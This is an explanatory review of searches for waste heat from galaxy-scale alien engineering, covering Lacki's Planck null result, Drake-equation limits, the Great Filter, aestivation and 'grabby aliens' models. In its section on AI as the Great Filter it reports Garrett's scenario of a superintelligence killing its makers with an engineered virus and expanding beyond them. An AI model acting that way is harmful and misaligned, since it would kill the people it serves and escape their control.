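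Nested shells do help with activities other than ideal computing, such as running habitats, industry or computers that use far more than Landauer's minimum. Each shell can use the energy and pass it outward as heat for the next shell to use. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could do useful work totaling 3.56 times the star's output. The total can exceed the star's output because it counts the same energy each time a shell uses it. Each colder shell needs about 100 times the area of the one inside it, so the builders might stop at any point. If they stopped at 30 K, their waste heat would come out in the far-infrared window, where the searches are weakest.

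### Black holes as heat sinks

A black hole is a much colder place to put waste heat than empty space. One with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, and larger ones are colder. In *Life under a black sun*, Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016) imagine a planet whose inhabitants take their energy from the warmer sky and dump their heat into a black hole. A civilization that did this would not need a huge radiating surface.

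The difficulty is that a black hole would draw little power from the CMB. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) reports, based on this team's results, that a black hole of one solar mass would yield only about 250 watts from today's CMB. Even in the early universe, when the CMB was at 300 K, a supermassive black hole would have provided about 3 × 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Lacki calculates that a black hole of 100 million solar masses now absorbs about 9 billionths of a solar luminosity from the CMB. By comparison, the Milky Way's starlight is 65 billion solar luminosities.

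Builders could try to send starlight into the black hole instead, but it is a very small target. To radiate the Milky Way's whole output as heat through the same area, they would need a temperature of about 140,000 K. That is much hotter than starlight, so they would have to do work to raise the temperature instead of extracting work by lowering it.

Dropping energy into a black hole creates far more entropy than a blackbox could, but Lacki doubts that anyone could use that entropy for computing. It comes back out only as the hole evaporates, which could take more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. He adds that builders feeding a central black hole would still need to move gas inward, and might use a blackbox's dust to do it. A patient civilization could live on the little energy available from the CMB alone, but it would not be a Type III civilization, and waste-heat searches would not find it.

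### Taking only part of the starlight

A civilization could also enclose most of a galaxy's stars without capturing most of the galaxy's light. Faint stars far outnumber bright ones and need much smaller spheres. In *Sunscreen*, Lacki modelled galaxies in which builders enclose every star below a chosen luminosity. The ranges below cover galaxies with different histories of star formation.

| Builders enclose all stars fainter than | Starlight that still escapes |
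|---|---|
| 1 solar luminosity | 80–99.9% |
| 10 solar luminosities | 64–99.7% |
| 100 solar luminosities | 41–98% |
| 1,000 solar luminosities | 16–92% |

Galaxies that have stopped forming stars lose the most light, because they have no young, bright stars to outshine the missing ones. A threshold of one solar luminosity barely changes a galaxy's colours. Above about 30 solar luminosities, the colours become unnatural, and red galaxies generally turn redder in visible light while blue ones turn bluer.

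Waste heat could reveal some of these galaxies. The method used by Curtis and colleagues could easily detect a quiet galaxy if spheres at 300 K absorbed 20% of its light, but every search so far would miss a young, star-forming galaxy that lost only 0.1%. Coverage might also be patchy, since distant parts of a galaxy could hardly coordinate a single building plan.

Builders who wanted concentrated power might instead enclose only the brightest stars, which would be easier to detect. Lacki finds that the galaxy's colours would still look natural until they had enclosed every star above one solar luminosity. But enclosing the stars above about 300 solar luminosities would already capture at least a quarter of the light in every type of galaxy he modelled. The resulting heat would resemble that of a starburst or a dusty active nucleus, except that it would come from a region about 10 kiloparsecs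 across instead of a compact core.

A civilization might also spread through a galaxy while using very little energy. If each of 100 billion stars hosted a society at Kardashev's original Type I level, the societies would together use a thousandth of a solar luminosity. Even if each used all the sunlight that reaches a planet like the Earth, the total would be about 45 solar luminosities. No survey of other galaxies could detect either amount, so the null results are not evidence against settled galaxies of this kind.

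Lacki offers a partial reply in his 2016 paper, which he presents as a guess. He suggests that alien goals probably look random to us, and that more ways of acting produce a lot of entropy than a little, so a goal picked at random is likely to use a lot of energy. This assumes that every pattern of activity is about equally likely, which need not be true of beings who have to gather the energy and material themselves.

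### Waiting for a colder universe

Civilizations might instead be saving their energy for later, as Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017). They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons. As the universe expands, the CMB cools and Landauer's minimum falls with it. By their estimate, a civilization that saved its resources for the far future could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it could now. On this view, advanced civilizations exist, but we see no Dyson spheres because those civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool.

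Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by passing it to the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of systems that are far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can pass its entropy to them bit for bit, whatever the background temperature. For example, a million blank bits of memory can take up a million bits of errors as well today as in a trillion years.

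If this reply is right, the hypothesis no longer gives civilizations a physical reason to wait. Some might still wait for other reasons, but the hypothesis would explain an empty sky only if nearly all of them did, because the active ones would still be building and giving off heat.

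## What the null result implies for Fermi arguments and expansionist AI

If even one early civilization had set out to settle the Milky Way, it should have finished long ago. A ship moving at 3% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 3 million years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. Yet we see no sign of settlers, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a preference for staying at home could not explain it, because every civilization would have to share that preference for billions of years. Lacki calls this the Fermi–Hart argument and extends it to other galaxies. If travel between stars is practical, some of those galaxies should be visibly engineered by now.

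The title of Lacki's paper alludes to a 1980 article in which the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the absence of self-copying probes means the Milky Way has no other civilizations. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes would consume whole regions of the universe, so any sensible civilization would ban them. Lacki thinks both sides dismissed galactic engineering too early, because nobody had searched other galaxies for it.

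### A Drake equation for galaxies

The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations exist by multiplying the rate at which stars form, the chance of each later step and the time a civilization lasts. Lacki runs it backwards, using the number of Type III civilizations found to limit the chances:

*f*life × *f*intelligence × *f*technology × *f*III = *N*/(*P* × *L*)

The terms on the left are the chances that a habitable planet develops life, that life becomes intelligent, that intelligence develops technology, and that a technological civilization becomes Type III. *N* is the number of Type III civilizations in the volume searched, *P* is the number of habitable planets that form there each year, and *L* is how long the evidence of such a civilization lasts.

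The Planck search covered the equivalent of about one cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). Lacki assumes that 50 million solar masses of stars form in that volume each year, roughly the rate when the Sun was born. At an average of 0.35 solar masses per star, that is 143 million stars a year. With one habitable planet for every hundred stars, *P* is 1.4 million a year. If the evidence lasts a million years, the search has in effect sampled 1.4 trillion planets. Setting *N* to 1 then gives a limit of 7 × 10⁻¹³.

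That figure allows for one expected detection. The 95% limit on the number of blackboxes allows for three, and doing the same here would raise the figure to about 2 × 10⁻¹². Strictly, both figures apply only to civilizations that build blackboxes.

### How long the evidence lasts

The limit is inversely proportional to *L*, which could differ from Lacki's million years by a factor of a thousand. *N* is 1 throughout the table.

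| Lifespan of the evidence | What would set it | Limit on the four chances combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | Time for light to cross a galaxy, the minimum | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 330,000 years | Collisions between motes on random orbits | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 million years | Lacki's reference value | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 30 million years | Turbulent gas stirring up unguided motes | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 billion years | Continuous upkeep | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

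The collision time is short because the screen is opaque. A line of sight through it meets about one mote, so a mote that crosses the galaxy also tends to hit about one other. Motes would last longer in orderly streams. If they moved at 10 kilometres per second relative to one another, instead of 200, they would survive for about 7 million years by Lacki's formula. His stated figure is 70 million years, which fits only the shortest wires. Turbulence in the interstellar gas would break up unguided streams within about 30 million years anyway.

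Swarms around single stars fare much worse. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) finds that the time between collisions is roughly one orbital period divided by the swarm's covering fraction. A full Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with collectors on random orbits, would have a collision time of about two months. Fragments from the first collisions would smash other collectors, and this chain reaction could destroy the swarm in a little over two days.

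Builders would start with orbits that don't cross, but planets and companion stars disturb those orbits. A planet like Jupiter can swing a steeply tilted orbit back and forth in about 150,000 years. Once the builders stop correcting the orbits, most swarms are likely to be short-lived by cosmic standards.

Cold swarms far from their stars last longer, so Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, expects them to make up much of any surviving population. Even so, he asks whether a Type III civilization could have filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and vanished without a trace, though some of its dust might still lie in lunar soil. The Planck result is therefore strong evidence against blackboxes that are maintained for hundreds of millions of years, but much weaker evidence against civilizations that build one and soon die out.

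### Is humanity alone?

A product as small as 7 × 10⁻¹³ must have at least one very small factor. The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that a planet gives rise to a civilization visible across space. If life or intelligence almost never arises, humanity has already passed the filter and has few neighbours, but if civilizations like ours are common and almost never expand, the filter is still ahead of us.

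The null result cannot distinguish these cases, so Lacki adds an assumption. He combines the first three chances into *f*before, calls the last one *f*after, and assumes that each is equally likely to be the larger. At the midpoint, both equal the square root of 7 × 10⁻¹³, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

He then estimates how many technological civilizations the Milky Way contains. The galaxy forms about 2 solar masses of stars a year, or 5.7 stars, which gives 0.057 habitable planets a year. Multiplying that by 8 × 10⁻⁷ and by a lifespan of a billion years gives 46 civilizations. Lacki prints 16, which is the result if you don't divide by the average mass of a star.

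Neither number supports his conclusion that "at most a few technological societies have ever arisen in the Milky Way". At the corrected rate, about 460 would have arisen in 10 billion years. If civilizations last only 10,000 years, the expected number at any moment is 0.0005, so humanity could still be alone today.

The figure of 46 is also a midpoint, although Lacki writes it as an upper limit. If *f*before were a thousand times larger and *f*after a thousand times smaller, the same null result would allow 46,000 civilizations. The estimate also depends on how the chances are grouped, as Lacki acknowledges. If each of the four original chances were equally likely to be the tiny one, the filter would have a 75% chance of being behind us, compared with 50% for two groups.

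Lacki gives reasons to think *f*after is fairly large. Civilizations might need enormous particle accelerators to learn the limits of physics, or want to gather resources before the expansion of the universe carries other galaxies out of reach. These motives are plausible, but nobody knows how common they are. His "provisional, cautious yes" to the idea that we are alone therefore depends more on judgements about motives than on the Planck data.

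### Cosmic Pessimism

Lacki's overall view, which he calls Cosmic Pessimism, is that we have no neighbours in the local universe and a large chance of destroying ourselves, even though interstellar travel is possible. Early filters would not make our future safe. If *f*after were one in a thousand, it would be far above 8 × 10⁻⁷, but 999 of every 1,000 technological civilizations would still fail to become Type III.

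Lacki's main example of a future danger is a dust screen around the Earth. A screen with an optical depth of 1 in visible light would cool the surface by roughly 60 K and freeze it within months. A screen that blocked infrared light instead would trap the Earth's heat, raise the temperature by tens of kelvins and perhaps boil the oceans. A screen a hundred times thinner would change the temperature by about 1 K, which might tempt governments to use one against global warming.

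A full metal screen would take about 100 million tonnes of wire. At the launch price Lacki assumes, $10,000 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $1,000 trillion, ten times the figure in his paper. Carbon nanotubes would reduce the mass to 14 million tonnes and the cost to $140 trillion. Wires on random orbits would also collide within seconds, so an attacker would have to place them very precisely or give them guidance.

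Larger civilizations would face similar dangers. A Dyson sphere's waste heat could ruin the planets inside it, and one part of a blackbox could hoard energy that other parts need. Lacki concludes that spreading into space may never make a civilization permanently safe. These examples show that expansion brings new hazards, but not that most civilizations succumb to them. The null result doesn't show that either, because the search would also have found nothing if no other civilization had ever existed.

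### AI as the Great Filter

If artificial intelligences lived in a galaxy's dust, as Lacki imagines, a machine civilization might turn its galaxy into a blackbox without setting out to rebuild it. This makes the search relevant to the idea that AI explains why we see no other civilizations.

Garrett, the radio astronomer who had checked the warm-galaxy candidates, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI ends most civilizations before they can settle a second planet. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel. Rival groups might use AI weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus. Either way, a civilization would be detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the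 Drake equation, the Milky Way would contain one or two such civilizations at a time.

The obvious objection to AI as the filter is that a superintelligence able to replace its makers could also expand. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argued that if AI were the filter, "we would see the artifacts of it out there", unless it stopped growing before it became visible. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes a related point about self-replicating probes, which need AI to work. Once a civilization has built them, its extinction no longer explains the silence, because the probes can carry on without it.

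Garrett partly concedes this, writing that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He also counts the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations as evidence for a filter. For AI to be that filter, the machines must usually be destroyed along with their makers or stay small. Nuclear war could destroy both, but the engineered virus would leave the superintelligence intact, and Garrett does not explain what would then stop it from expanding.

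Defenders of the AI filter can reply that a superintelligence may have no reason to expand. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Dark Planet*, one participant argued that an advanced AI might find it more efficient to compute at very small scales near home, so the absence of Dyson spheres would not rule out AI as the filter. This argument works only if nearly every AI makes the same choice, so Hart's objection applies here too.

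*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) rejects the claim that rational AI would have no reason to expand, which it attributes to a 2026 article by Popov. Whether expansion is rational depends on an AI's goals, and sending out probes or archives could serve goals such as preserving knowledge or reducing the risk of extinction. These quiet forms of expansion would use too little energy for any galaxy survey to detect.

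The Planck result counts most clearly against the possibility that technological civilizations are common and usually give rise to AI that builds long-lasting blackboxes. Suppose one habitable planet in a thousand produced a technological civilization. The 95% limit then means that no more than about one in 500 million of those civilizations led to a blackbox lasting a million years. If instead one technological civilization in ten led to such a blackbox, no more than about one habitable planet in 50 billion could have produced a technological civilization.

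The null result cannot distinguish a universe without other civilizations from one where AI destroys its makers and itself, does not expand, or expands without being detected. It also provides no evidence about how an AI treats its makers, since a blackbox would look the same whether they were alive inside it or long dead. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous to the people who build it.

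### Why fast expanders are hard to see

An AI that expanded between galaxies at close to the speed of light could also escape the searches. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) defines expanding civilizations as those that aim to control as many resources as possible because resources help them achieve their other goals. The definition fits biological and machine civilizations equally well.

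Suppose such a civilization starts 700 megaparsecs (2.3 billion light-years) away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light takes 2.3 billion years to reach us and its ships take 2.54 billion. Observers here could see it coming for about 250 million years before it controlled their galaxy, and few observers would live during that interval.

Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, worked out what this means for searches. The physicist S. Jay Olson assumed that civilizations able to fill one galaxy usually go on to others, and modelled them as spheres that start at random places and grow at a constant speed. The share of space still empty at time *t* is

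*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′]

where *f* is the rate at which expanders appear per unit of volume and *V* is the volume that one starting at time *t*′ has filled by time *t*. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given point, and the exponential is the chance that none does. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same model for individual galaxies.

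The rate *f* is unknown, so Olson inferred it from humanity's arrival time. If expanders were too common, they would have filled the universe before now, and humanity would be an improbably late arrival. The table gives his results for one of three models of how often intelligent life appears, along with the warning time from 700 megaparsecs.

| Expansion speed | Warning time (billion years) | Expanders visible if humanity arrived at the average time | If humanity arrived very late (two standard deviations) |
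|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 20.5 | 35 | 1,700 |
| 0.3*c* | 5.3 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 0.5*c* | 2.3 | 0.24 | 12 |
| 0.7*c* | 1.0 | 0.066 | 3.2 |
| 0.9*c* | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.61 |

These are averages for a perfect search of the whole visible universe. At 0.9*c* they stay below one in every scenario Olson tried, so finding nothing would be unsurprising even if expanders existed. Slow expansion is easier to test. At 0.1*c*, with humanity arriving at the average time, he expects one visible expander within a billion light-years, well within the distance at which Planck could detect a shrouded Milky Way. The Planck result is some evidence against that scenario if expanders build blackboxes. But Olson doubts that expansion would be so slow, because other researchers have concluded that even fairly simple fission rockets could exceed 0.3*c*.

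The same selection effect is central to the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Grabby civilizations expand steadily, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there. In the model, evolution must complete several very unlikely steps before a civilization appears. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore arise far in the future, around long-lived stars.

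Humanity then looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which civilizations like ours can't arise. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, we see none because they expand so fast that they have already reached most of the places from which they could be seen.

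Whether humanity is early depends on which planets can produce intelligent life. Olson allows each planet about 6 billion years to do so, which puts the average arrival time at 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, even without expanders. On that assumption, humanity's arrival at 13.8 billion years is only slightly early and needs no special explanation. The null result can't settle this disagreement, because Hanson and colleagues use the absence of visible expanders to infer that expanders travel fast.

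Their model also covers quiet civilizations, which never expand. If each lasts a million years, we should expect another to have existed at some time in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations turn grabby. We should expect one to be active there now only if the share is below about one in 10 million. A galaxy full of quiet civilizations would therefore mean that ours has very little chance of expanding.

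Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, ask more directly what a null result implies about our future. They use the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more probability to possible worlds with more observers in our situation. Slow expansion leaves more empty space for such observers, so the rule divides the prior probability of each expansion speed *v* (as a fraction of *c*) by *v*³. Someone who thought 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* equally likely would become 99.9% confident in the lower speed.

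A null result partly reverses this, because slow expanders should have been easier to see. If the search would have found a share *s* of the visible expanders, the divisor becomes *v*³ + *s*(1 − *v*³). Confidence in the lower speed falls to about 88% if *s* is 10%, and back to 50% if the search is perfect. Olson and Ord leave open what share existing surveys would have found.

The self-indication assumption also lowers estimates of the chance that a civilization like ours ever expands, which includes the chance of surviving long enough to try. But if the rate at which civilizations arise is uncertain over many orders of magnitude, a null result leaves the lowered estimate unchanged, however thorough the search. In the model, the estimate recovers only if humanity begins to expand between galaxies.
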